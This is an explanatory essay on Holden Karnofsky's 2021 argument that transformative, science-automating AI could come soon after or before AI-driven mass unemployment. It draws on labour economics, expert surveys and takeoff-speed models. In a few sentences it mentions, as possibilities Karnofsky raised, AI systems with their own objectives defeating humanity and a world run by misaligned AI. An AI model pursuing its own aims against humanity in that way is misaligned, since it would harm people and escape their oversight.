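# Holden Karnofsky on how far job-displacing AI is from transformative AI

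## Mass unemployment and transformative AI as separate worries before October 2021

In the 2010s, people publicly discussed two large worries about artificial intelligence. One was that machines might outcompete people at so many jobs that a large part of the population would stay unemployed. The other was that sufficiently capable AI might change civilisation as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, or end it. People who discussed both tended to expect the loss of jobs first and the transformation much later. Holden Karnofsky doubted that the gap was so long, and gave his reasons in *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, a short blog post of 7 October 2021.

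Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few to donors, and by 2021 he was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation. On his blog, Cold Takes, he had been arguing that AI could make this century the most important in human history.

### Technological unemployment

Technological unemployment means a large, lasting rise in unemployment because machines outcompete people at too many jobs. Economies destroy and create jobs every day, so a truck driver who loses a job to a machine and finds warehouse work six months later has gone through ordinary turnover. In technological unemployment, a great many people lose their jobs to machines at once and can't find other work.

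In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes called technological unemployment a "new disease" of which his readers would hear a great deal. He meant the joblessness that arises when people discover ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He expected the new uses to catch up, and called the condition "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" on the way to a standard of living four to eight times higher within a century, when three-hour shifts might share out the remaining work. People who use the term now usually mean permanent unemployment, which Keynes did not predict.

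The fear of mass unemployment is much older. Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent on his 1589 knitting machine because she thought it would turn her subjects into beggars. The fear kept returning, and Autor (2015) writes in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that in the 1950s and early 1960s people worried enough about automation that President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission on it in 1964.

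In the 2010s the worry acquired a number, 47 per cent. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, wanted to know how much of existing American employment computers could in principle take over. Together with a group of machine-learning researchers they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if the equipment of the day could perform every one of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise, and they labelled only the jobs they felt surest about. They then took nine ratings of each occupation from O\*NET, a US government database of what jobs demand. The nine ratings stand for abilities that engineers had found hard to reproduce:

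- finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces;
- originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

Frey and Osborne used the 70 labelled jobs to train a statistical model (a Gaussian process classifier, which can fit curved as well as straight relationships) that gives an occupation a score *f* for how automatable it is, based on its nine ratings. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns the score into a probability, so a score of zero becomes one half and a high score becomes close to one. They applied the model to 702 occupations and counted the people working in each. Occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they called "high risk", held 47 per cent of US employment. Another 19 per cent of employment was in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 per cent was in those below 0.3.

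When Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the labelled jobs and tested it on the other half, it scored just under 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. That good score shows that the labels fitted the nine ratings consistently, but not that the people doing the labelling were right about machines. Frey and Osborne also claimed less for the 47 per cent figure than many who quoted it. They wrote of jobs that were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and declined to estimate how many would actually disappear, since that depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. The figure also wasn't a forecast of 47 per cent unemployment, because in their model workers who lose automatable tasks move to the tasks that remain.

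Their ranking did imply an order of events, though. Jobs in transport, office support and factory production would be automated first. Automation would then slow, in a "technological plateau", until engineers worked out how to reproduce creative and social intelligence. Managers, teachers, scientists and engineers would become vulnerable only after that plateau. Occupations with higher pay and education had lower risk. Frey and Osborne attributed scientists' safety to the creativity of their work, and conceded that computers might fully replace them, but only in the long run.

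Economists' standard reply to such worries was that displaced workers find other work. Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, grants that automation replaces labour in the tasks it takes over, and that this is usually why firms buy it. But he argues that it also raises output, which increases the demand for labour, and makes people more productive at whatever the machine cannot do. As computers take over routine tasks that can be written down as rules, he argues, problem-solving, adaptability and creativity become more valuable. Frey and Osborne's own list includes an example from legal work. They rated paralegals as high risk and lawyers as low risk, and expected cheaper legal research to help the lawyers.

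In 2021, the historical record supported the economists. Their reply depends on people keeping an advantage at some useful tasks, and past machines had always left many such tasks.

### Transformative AI and PASTA

Karnofsky wrote mainly about a different kind of change. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (August 2021), he defined transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring the world into a "new, qualitatively different future". His examples of events on that scale are the emergence of humans, the Agricultural Revolution and the Industrial Revolution. The definition is based on AI's effects and includes no test of intelligence or mention of jobs.

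He then described one kind of AI that he thought would qualify, which he called PASTA, the Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology, either as a single system or as a collection of systems working together.

Automating research would matter more than automating, say, accountancy because of a feedback loop that Karnofsky had first described for a hypothetical machine that copies people. New ideas come from minds, and for now those minds are human. Computers help, but they cannot do everything needed to have new ideas and get themselves copied more efficiently, so slow human population growth limits the whole process. Karnofsky calls this a bottleneck, meaning a step that AI cannot do or speed up and that therefore sets the pace for everything else.

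Suppose that AI systems do research as well as people do. Some of their ideas will be about better or cheaper ways to make such systems. Those ideas make it possible to run more systems, which produce more ideas, some of which again help to make more systems. The systems could also copy themselves for a short job or run at different speeds. An accountancy program, however good, does not help to make more accountancy programs in this way.

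In Karnofsky's view, AI that is only as good as humans at making more PASTA would be enough for the loop to produce explosive progress. He mentions recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly edits itself into something more capable, as something that might or might not happen. But the loop does require every necessary step to be automated, because if even one still waits for a person, progress is again limited to human speed. In the roadmap to *The Most Important Century*, the collected series on Cold Takes, Karnofsky concedes that he could have done more to address how complete the automation has to be.

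Karnofsky introduced the term PASTA partly to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of artificial general intelligence, the idea of a machine that can do whatever a person can. He thought something narrower would be enough, because the loop needs only research and engineering skills. Developers could train some systems to write papers, others to design or criticise blueprints and manufacturing processes, and others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, with "manager" systems assigning the work. Each system might have its own customers and improve for its own commercial reasons, until together they could do everything in science and technology that used to require a human. He called this picture "radically oversimplified", but it shows that AI could meet the definition without being able to do unrelated jobs such as driving a truck.

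Karnofsky's "most important century" thesis holds that this century could be the most consequential in human history, chiefly because somebody may build PASTA in it. He thought the resulting explosion in technology could quickly lead to digital people (minds running on computers) or to AI systems that have their own objectives and defeat humanity, and that the outcome might spread through the galaxy and stay stable for billions of years. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

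### Jobs first, science last

In the same post, Karnofsky described a sequence that some people "seem to casually imagine", in which AI takes over the work of truck drivers and assembly-line workers, then teachers and IT support staff, then doctors and lawyers, and finally scientists. This sequence is close to the one Frey and Osborne had reached with their nine ratings. If this order is right, mass unemployment would give decades of warning before anything like PASTA.

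Many AI researchers held a similar view. The fullest record is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017). In May and June 2016 the team surveyed people who had published in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 people contacted, 352 (21 per cent) replied. For each milestone, some respondents gave the years by which it would have a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Their median date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent.

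The table lists those dates beside the plain median answers, which the same team published in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). Karnofsky quotes the averaged date for AI research. All of these are beliefs from 2016.

| Milestone | 50% date, averaged curve | Median answer: years until a 50% chance | Median answer: chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 2027 | 10 | 75% |
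| Retail salesperson | 2031 | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 2053 | 30 | 20% |
| Mathematical research | about 2059 | 50 | 20% |
| AI researcher | about 2104 | 50 | 1% |
| Every task | about 2061 | 40 | 10% |
| Every occupation | about 2138 | 90 | 0.01% |

Truck driving and retail come long before research in every column. In the averaged curves, retail comes 28 years before publishable mathematics and 73 years before AI research.

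The sizes of these gaps are not very reliable. "Every task" in the table is what Grace and colleagues call high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI research is one of those tasks, so its automation cannot come four decades after that point, and the automation of every occupation cannot come almost eight decades after it. Much of the inconsistency seems to come from how the questions were worded. People who first considered particular occupations gave far later dates than people who went straight to the general question, and for the 20-year horizon the two groups' answers differed by a factor of a thousand. AI Impacts also warns against comparing the mathematics row with the AI research row, because one question described a narrow task and the other a whole occupation. Karnofsky concluded that the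 respondents "weren't thinking very hard about the questions". A third of them said they had thought little or very little about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

The survey also did not directly address the worry about jobs, because respondents were instructed to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. They gave 2027 as the date when a machine *could* replace a truck driver, not when drivers would lose their jobs, let alone fail to find others.

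The survey's respondents also rated a version of the feedback loop argument, that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Half thought this unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29 per cent thought it likely or quite likely. They were less doubtful about a slower version. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that it would within thirty.

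Toby Walsh asked about both worries in a single survey, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that his experts expected a significant number of occupations to be at risk within two decades. The AI specialists' median date for an even chance of machines that could do most professions as well as a typical human was 2061, and the roboticists' was 2065, both more than forty years after the survey. The non-experts, readers of an online article about a poker-playing program, said 2039, which leaves hardly any gap between the threat to jobs and human-level machines. In a later survey of machine-learning researchers, conducted in late 2019 and published as *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), respondents gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, much as others in their field had three years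 before.

Karnofsky saw no good reason to count on AI working its way up from truck driver to scientist, a progression he called "polite." Computers played superhuman chess in 1997, but telling photographs of dogs from photographs of cats was still a competition problem in 2013. Ranking human jobs by pay or schooling would not have predicted that order. He considered another path, on which AI matches the hardest thinking that insects can do, then mice, then monkeys, then people. On that path, AI might not pass a fourth-grader's science exam until very shortly before it could do science.

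## Karnofsky's argument of October 2021 and his own qualifications

If AI doesn't work its way up the ladder of human jobs in order, mass unemployment may give little warning of anything larger. Karnofsky made that case on 7 October 2021 in a post that takes about four minutes to read. He allowed that the usual view "could be right" and offered only an intuition that people exaggerate the gap. He named no year, and the nearest he came to a probability was "a solid chance". As a series of steps, his argument runs like this:

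1. When machines take over one job, the people who did it move to other jobs. If trucks drove themselves, more than 3 million Americans would need new work, and they would find it. After centuries of automation, US unemployment in 2021 was about where it had been 50 years before, at around 5 to 6 per cent.
2. To keep those drivers out of work for good, AI would have to outperform them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for.
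3. AI that good could do everything that, say, 10 per cent of people can do. That might take human-level language, logic, fine motor control and skill with other people.
4. AI that can do everything successful scientists and engineers do is PASTA, and it would be odd if PASTA took decades longer.
5. PASTA might even come first, because research may not require certain kinds of handwork and social skill.

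Karnofsky's argument starts from economists' standard reply to fears about automation, which he accepts. Economists usually conclude from it that there is little to fear, but he concludes that AI would have to be formidable for the reply to stop holding.

His argument depends mostly on the second step, so he lists work that a former truck driver might still find. Some people will want a human to look after them. Some intricate physical tasks suit human hands, and his general sense was that AI software was improving faster than robots. AI developers might pay people for training data on cases where their systems struggle. Somebody could interview neighbours to collect information that is otherwise hard to get. Richer customers might want food from small, humane or picturesque farms. He thinks these jobs could pay quite well, because automation elsewhere would create more wealth, and more of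 it would be spent on the few things that only people could provide.

Frey and Osborne rated some of these jobs as likely to be automated. On their scale, where 1 means almost certainly automatable, interviewers score 0.94, miscellaneous farm workers 0.87 and personal care aides 0.74, while home health aides (0.39) and childcare workers (0.08) score lower. Heavy truck drivers score 0.79, so a driver who became an interviewer would move to a job with a higher score. However, Frey and Osborne asked only whether a machine could do the tasks, whereas Karnofsky's examples depend partly on what customers want. He suggests that robot-run farms might be hard to market. He also doesn't need to be right about every job on his list, as long as enough jobs of some kind remain.

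The 10 per cent in the third step is a placeholder. Truck drivers are only about 2 per cent of American workers, so even if all of them stayed unemployed, that would fall well short of mass unemployment. A tenth of the population having no skills that employers would pay for would count. Job-displacing AI therefore doesn't have to match the average worker, and the question is how far AI that matches the least employable tenth is from AI that matches scientists.

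### "Soon after" and "even before"

Karnofsky concludes that PASTA could come soon after job-displacing AI or before it. He bases each possibility on a different view of ability.

"Soon after" makes most sense if ability is roughly a single scale, so that an AI's language, logic, manual and social skills improve together, and if the least employable workers and the best scientists are close together on that scale. "Even before" makes sense only if abilities are separable, so that an AI could design a superb experiment and still be unable to change the sheets under a patient. But in that case, an AI that can do everything a tenth of people can do might still be a long way from doing research, since skill at manual work doesn't guarantee skill at forming hypotheses. Evidence for "even before" therefore weakens the reasoning behind "soon after".

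The post's conclusion holds up against this better than one might expect. Karnofsky concludes that by the time AI can replace everything low-skilled people do, or even earlier, the "wild sci-fi" effects could be the bigger concern. To see what this requires, we can split ability into everyday reasoning, scientific reasoning, and handwork together with social skill. Job-displacing AI needs everyday reasoning, handwork and social skill, while PASTA, on Karnofsky's account, mainly needs scientific reasoning. The years below are invented and count from an arbitrary start.

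| Everyday reasoning | Handwork and social skill | Scientific reasoning | Job-displacing AI | PASTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 15 | Year 12 | Year 15, soon after |
| Year 10 | Year 30 | Year 15 | Year 30 | Year 15, well before |
| Year 10 | Year 12 | Year 50 | Year 12 | Year 50, decades after |

Karnofsky's conclusion holds if AI gets from everyday to scientific reasoning quickly, regardless of progress in robotics. If that step takes a long time, his conclusion holds only if manual work or social skill takes AI about as long. The usual view requires AI to succeed early at both manual work and social skill but take much longer to reach scientific reasoning. This is possible, but more specific than casual statements of the view suggest.

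Karnofsky offers little direct evidence that the gap between AI outcompeting low-skilled people and AI outcompeting high-skilled people will be short. He writes that a gap of decades seems "intuitively a bit weird", and worries that the idea comes from "anthropomorphizing AI", or assuming that the same things will be easy and hard for AI as for people. This criticism is fair against anyone who ranks jobs by how long people take to learn them, but it applies less to Frey and Osborne, who started from what engineers had found hard to build. It also only removes a reason to expect a long gap. It doesn't show that the gap will be short, because research could turn out to be one of the things that are hard for AI.

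One reader, commenting under a later copy of the post, thought the usual order might even be reversed, and cited Frey and Osborne, who had rated insurance underwriters as far more likely than make-up artists to lose their work to computers. The scores in their appendix are 0.99 for underwriters and 0.01 for theatrical make-up artists, although underwriters were among the 70 occupations that the team had labelled by hand. Other pairs, such as accountants at 0.94 and hairdressers at 0.11, also fit the reader's view, but they are exceptions to the pattern that better-paid work scores lower. Computer scientists doing research, for example, score 0.015 and mathematicians 0.047.

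So the comment supports only part of Karnofsky's argument. It shows that desk work can be easier to automate than face-to-face work, but automating insurance underwriting does not produce machines that invent better machines. The reader also conceded that one could call make-up artists more skilled than underwriters, in which case the example doesn't show that more skilled work can be easier to automate.

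In a later guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, Karnofsky summarised only the post's bolder conclusion. He wrote that people might not see sustained unemployment from AI before they see "wackier things like a world run by misaligned AI", meaning AI that pursues aims of its own.

### What the argument takes for granted

Karnofsky states some of his assumptions openly. One is that people become permanently unemployed only when machines beat them at essentially everything, which economists have since disputed. Another is that research may not need all the handwork and social skill that would keep other people employed. He leaves others unstated:

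- The work that stays hard to automate is plentiful enough for everyone whom machines displace. He names kinds of work but doesn't estimate how many people each could employ.
- Whatever makes AI good at the jobs of the least employable tenth also takes it most of the way to science.
- AI that can do a job soon gets the job. Karnofsky compares the dates at which AI becomes capable of things, but unemployment also depends on whether employers buy the machines.

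He also sets aside temporary displacement as ordinary turnover. A few years in which millions of people lost their jobs and slowly found others would not refute his argument, though this might well be the next problem AI causes.

The clearest evidence against the post would be if machines made a tenth of the population unemployable and human scientists still had to do the research decades later. Lasting mass unemployment caused by AI that was plainly bad at most ordinary jobs would count against his second step. Truck drivers losing their jobs to driverless trucks and finding other work would not count against him, because he predicts this. He says only that PASTA "could" come soon after or before mass unemployment, so a single outcome could make his intuition look poor without strictly contradicting it.

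The assumption about manual work is the most awkward for Karnofsky. In August 2021, he illustrated PASTA with an imaginary game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement", in which an AI makes moves and a panel of human judges rates how much each move speeds up science. The moves include downloading papers, adding notes to a file, writing instructions for new experiments and designing manufacturing processes. All of this is desk work, and people or robots still have to carry out the experiments. If people do, AI is not yet doing all the human work that research requires. If robots do, PASTA needs at least some of the manual skill whose difficulty was supposed to hold back job-displacing AI.

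### The last 1 per cent

Karnofsky took up this problem himself three weeks later in *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on 28 October 2021, where he called full automation the weakest point of his series. Someone could agree that AI able to do everything in research would transform the world, and still ask what would happen if it could do only 99 per cent. Perhaps AI could propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulators to approve them. The missing 1 per cent might become a bottleneck and make progress much less dramatic. Even with full automation, everyone might still have to wait for experiments to finish.

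The same doubt affects his forecasts, which draw on surveys of AI researchers. Researchers asked about machines that can do every task may have pictured something slightly weaker, or a machine that matches human intellect but that people don't instinctively trust. AI that falls slightly short could have much smaller effects.

Karnofsky judged the criticism "about right as stated". People could keep a few tasks, he thought, but only a small and limited set.

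Simple arithmetic, which is not his, shows how much the leftover tasks matter. Suppose a research project consists of equally long tasks in sequence, and AI does a fraction *f* of them instantly. The rest take as long as before, so the project takes 1 − *f* of its old time and runs at most 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That limit is 2 times as fast at 50 per cent automation, 10 times at 90 per cent and 100 times at 99 per cent.

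The missing 1 per cent would have to take up much more than 1 per cent of the time to limit progress as much as Karnofsky feared. If it took only 1 per cent and AI did the rest instantly, the work would still go a hundred times faster. But if a project has 100 steps and AI does 99 of them instantly, while the last is a clinical trial that used to take half of the total time, the project goes only twice as fast. The speed-up is also smaller if AI is quick but not instantaneous. If AI does 99 per cent of the work at ten times human speed, the whole project goes about nine times faster.

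This arithmetic limits the speed of a single project, but AI might run a great many projects at once. Karnofsky had said something similar two days before the October post on jobs, in The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*. Klein objected that new drugs need human trials, which AI doesn't obviously make faster. Karnofsky granted that health might always be "bottlenecked by human trials", but said that enough minds and simulations could produce a very large number of candidate drugs at once, even if everyone then had to wait a few years for the results. That would increase the number of new drugs but not the speed of developing each one, and each candidate would still need its own trial patients.

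His main reply in the post of 28 October was that AI doesn't have to automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI systems to keep improving four things:

- computers;
- solar panels, for energy;
- robots for mining and manufacturing;
- space probes, which could build more computers in space, where energy and metal are abundant.

Each of these helps to produce more of the others, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively while medicine, teaching and care continued at their old pace. In terms of the arithmetic, he is choosing activities in which little has to wait for people. When Klein asked how such growth would give people the houses and cars they want, Karnofsky answered that it might not. He said that a growing population of AIs spreading through space, with no way to turn its wealth into better human lives, would be "really bad news" but still enormously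 important.

Robots are on the list, however, and slow progress in robotics was one of his reasons for thinking that PASTA might come before mass unemployment. The two ideas can be reconciled, because a robot in a purpose-built mine doesn't need a nurse's dexterity or manner. But someone has to build the first mines and factories, and the loop can't run faster than its slowest physical step. People might do much of that early work under the direction of AI, in which case the explosion could begin while there are still plenty of jobs.

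Karnofsky admitted that he had not thoroughly shown that AI could avoid bottlenecks, and he hoped someone would examine the question more closely. He expected such an examination to support his view, partly because so few activities would need to be fully automated. He also relied on many conversations and on his sense of who was well informed, and acknowledged that this was less reliable than a detailed account of what AI could automate.

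### Regulation and safety nets in January 2023

In January 2023, when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him for the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky still called the bottleneck the "single best criticism" of his thesis. But he now explained in more detail why it might not hold research back. Once AI can form scientific hypotheses as people do, he argued, a potentially huge population of thinkers can look for ways around whatever remains slow, for instance by simulating experiments. Patel objected that energy and AI are among humanity's most recent advances, which suggests they would be among the hardest to automate. Karnofsky answered that the hardest tasks might be ones that have little to do with intellect, such as winning trust, making business deals, caring for the sick and taking the cap off a bottle of water. He doubted that these would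 hold up research and development as much.

He then restated the 2021 argument, which he said came from one of his "more obscure" posts. He added that AI might take a scientist's job more easily than a teacher's for reasons unrelated to its ability. Teachers and doctors work under regulation, and people may want a human teacher, whereas scientists can work with AI in their own laboratories and make discoveries that change the world.

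In this version he compared transformative AI with AI that could take every human's job. This claim is easier to defend than the 2021 one because "every job" includes the scientist's, so AI could not take them all without being able to do research. In 2021 he had compared PASTA with AI that makes only low-skilled people unemployable, and either of those could come first.

The argument also affected what he thought governments should do. In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, published on Cold Takes the same month, he considered whether countries should set up a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, before AI causes lasting unemployment. The case for acting early is that the programme might be easier to establish now than later. Karnofsky was "less than convinced". He questioned how big a problem technological unemployment would be,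 and he didn't see why the policy would be easier to pass before mass unemployment than during it. He also thought it very hard to design any policy today that would reliably make things better in a radically changed world.

His first reason follows from the 2021 post. The second would apply even if the post were wrong, but it fits poorly with his view of how fast AI could change things. In his guide to the AI posts on Cold Takes, he wrote that society can't be counted on to handle the challenges of AI by "adapting as we go". Waiting for mass unemployment before building a safety net would be an example of that approach.

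## Objections to the argument and estimates of the gap from 2022 on

Few published works respond directly to Karnofsky's post. Most of the relevant research tests one of his premises, usually as part of work on another question. Economists have studied what makes people stop working and whether they start again, and forecasters have estimated how quickly AI might go from doing a fraction of the economy's work to doing all of it.

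### Why people stop working

Karnofsky assumed that machines keep people out of work permanently only if they outperform people at essentially every paid task. Even this might not be enough, because under the old economic principle of comparative advantage, a party that is worse at every task can still gain by specialising where it is least behind.

Suppose an AI system can spend an hour either answering 20 customer letters or doing chip design worth $100 (the numbers are invented). A person can answer 4 letters an hour and can't design chips. If computing power is scarce, every hour the AI spends on letters costs its owner $100 of chip design, or $5 a letter. A firm can therefore pay the person up to $20 an hour, even though the AI is five times faster at answering letters.

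If computing power becomes plentiful and an hour of the same AI costs $10, a letter costs 50 cents and the person's hour is worth $2. Hardly anyone would work for that. Someone whose reservation wage (the lowest pay they will accept) is $12 an hour stops answering letters once the AI costs less than $60 an hour. If the legal minimum wage is $10, someone willing to work for $8 loses the job once the AI costs less than $50 an hour.

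The AI got no better at answering letters between the two cases. The most a firm will pay for an hour of the person's work is the price of an hour of AI, multiplied by the person's hourly output and divided by the AI's. So the AI doesn't have to be faster than the person to lower that maximum. A system that answered only 2 letters an hour but cost $1 an hour to run would also lower it to $2.

How long comparative advantage protects people therefore depends on how scarce computing power stays. The essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* accepts the principle but points out that it guarantees no particular wage or number of jobs. In the comments, one reader defended the principle with the argument from scarcity and added that goods would get cheaper, so a low wage might buy more than it does now. Another replied that the opportunity cost of using AI falls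 to zero if its owners can copy the systems and their infrastructure almost without limit.

The reservation wage depends on what else people can live on. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, has published an argument that artificial general intelligence could plausibly push wages below subsistence, but that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. Those who did might not look for work, and official statistics would then count them as outside the labour force rather than unemployed.

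These points affect Karnofsky's argument in different ways. Scarce computing power would delay mass unemployment and give PASTA more time to arrive first, while minimum and reservation wages would bring mass unemployment forward. Neither changes how good AI has to be at research. Cheap AI would leave people without work only once it undercut them in every job they could do, including those where customers want a human being.

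### Lasting losses from imports and robots

Karnofsky expected displaced workers to find other jobs. Research on two earlier shocks suggests he was right about the United States as a whole but too optimistic about many places in it.

Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied competition from Chinese imports in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They compared 722 local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, some of which had specialised in goods that China was beginning to export. Changes in American demand could also have affected imports, so they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of China's rising capacity. Each additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people in manufacturing jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. Other local employers did not make up the loss, and most of the fall in employment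 came from people leaving the labour force. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), the three economists found that employment in the hardest-hit places was still depressed in 2019, although the shock had levelled off around 2010.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used a similar design for industrial robots in *Robots and Jobs* (2020). They estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries and the number of robots those industries had installed. They used European robot adoption to separate technological progress from American conditions. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent.

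Some of the losses lasted for many years, even though neither Chinese factories nor welding robots outperformed Americans at essentially everything. This counts against the second step of Karnofsky's argument for particular people and towns, but much less against his claim about mass unemployment, because the effects were small nationally and US unemployment averaged under 4 per cent in 2019. Comparisons between places also can't easily capture jobs that cheaper goods created across the country.

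### Davidson's estimate of the gap

Karnofsky had no estimate of how long AI would take to go from doing ordinary work to doing science. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated a related gap, the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them.

Davidson weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Cognitive" tasks cover whatever the brain does or a person could do remotely, including the visual part of a plumber's job. AI can "readily" automate a task if organisations could profitably adapt their work to the AI within a year and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does the task. The starting point of 20 per cent is fairly arbitrary. He thought that 5 per cent might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and that at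 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world.

He measured the gap between the two points in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess was that training the more capable AI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. Developers can close that gap by spending more on training, buying better chips and improving their algorithms.

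In a simple version of the model, these efforts multiply effective compute by about three each year, so a factor of 10,000 takes about eight years. When Davidson modelled the obstacles to human investment more carefully, the estimate rose to about 12 years. When he let AI speed up research on chips and algorithms, it fell to about five. He then ran the model many times with different assumptions, and the median was about three years, partly because the gap also tends to be small when AI is easy to build. The table shows his results in years, assuming that full automation arrives by 2100.

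| Tasks automated | Estimate | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | Model | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Whole economy | Davidson's own view | 0.3 | 3 | 20 |
| Research on AI software and hardware | Model | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Research on AI software and hardware | Davidson's own view | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Karnofsky thinks people who lost a fifth of their tasks to AI would find other things to do, so AI at the 20 per cent point is not yet job-displacing AI. But job-displacing AI could surely do at least a fifth of tasks. If so, the time between job-displacing AI and AI that can do the desk work of science can't be longer than Davidson's whole gap. His median therefore supports Karnofsky's "soon after", but his 90th percentile allows for a wait of two decades, and laboratory work could lengthen either estimate.

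Davidson's model isn't independent support for Karnofsky's argument. Davidson did the work for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to lead, and thanks him for feedback. More importantly, Davidson assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the wider economy, which is close to what Karnofsky was arguing. The model also leaves out data as an input and any delay between developing AI and using it.

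Davidson explained his reasons in a January 2023 post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, yet chimpanzees perhaps couldn't do even 20 per cent of human tasks, which suggests a small gap. But people may already have automated more than 80 per cent of the cognitive tasks of 1700, mostly in farming, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest, which suggests a large one. He observed that most of the evidence for a small gap relies on treating intelligence as a single scale. Karnofsky's "soon after" depends on the same assumption. Davidson put the chance of a gap longer than five years at about 40 per cent.

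He also expected deployment to lag behind capability. He thought that, if AI did what people wanted, going from 20 per cent to more than 95 per cent of economic tasks actually automated would take about ten years, because workers would resist and organisations would be cautious. He expected less delay in AI research, where regulation is lighter and the laboratories have strong reasons to use their own systems. If he was right, AI could transform research while most workers still had their jobs, even if it had become able to do the research and those jobs at the same time.

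### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI researchers seemed to give much longer gaps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading venues. In late 2023, their combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116. A year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

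The 2016 survey produced the same puzzling order. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap of about 70 years, but the questions differed in more than one word. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. As in 2016, respondents considered particular jobs before the question about all occupations, and they also had to name one likely to be among the last automated. Some may have thought of physical work only when they read "occupations". Some may have given the date when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions told them not to.

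Other changes in wording also affected the answers greatly. When the team asked for the year in which every task would reach a given probability, respondents put a 50% chance 17 years away. When it asked for the probability by a given year, they put a 50% chance 34 years away. The gap between 2047 and 2116 is therefore not a sound estimate of the time between transformative AI and mass unemployment. In both questions, the team also told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, which excluded many of the jobs on Karnofsky's list.

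Some of the narrower answers fit his argument better. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new home in 17 years and to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 19, which puts skilled manual work and scientific work only two years apart. But they still held the old belief that science comes last, at least when thinking about whole careers. They most often named computing and mathematics as the last occupations to be automated, followed by the sciences.

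### The case for jobs first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defended that order in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They expect AI to automate much of the ordinary workforce before it can fully take over research. They were arguing against the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who had described scientific research as one of the main ways AI would change the world, but their conclusion also conflicts with Karnofsky's.

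Part of their case is economic. They estimate that public and private research together raised US productivity by about 0.4 per cent a year from 1988 to 2022, which is about a fifth of the roughly 1.9 per cent annual growth in output per hour of work. American firms and institutions also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research, so developers can earn more by automating ordinary work. This is a good reason to expect AI companies to sell office assistants, but it is weaker evidence about which work AI will be able to do first, and Karnofsky was comparing AI's abilities.

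Their argument about ability is a stronger objection to Karnofsky's view. They examined 14 tasks that the O\*NET database lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for only six. Of the five most important tasks, only one qualified, and the others involved work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. They also used a language model to label tasks across 12 research occupations, and again found a good deal of physical work and complicated computer work. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated many routine jobs.

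The best reply is that AI research has little in common with work in a medical laboratory. Nearly all of it happens on computers, and failed experiments usually harm nobody. Salaries are high, and AI companies know the work well because they do it themselves. They could automate it early and use the results to speed up everything else.

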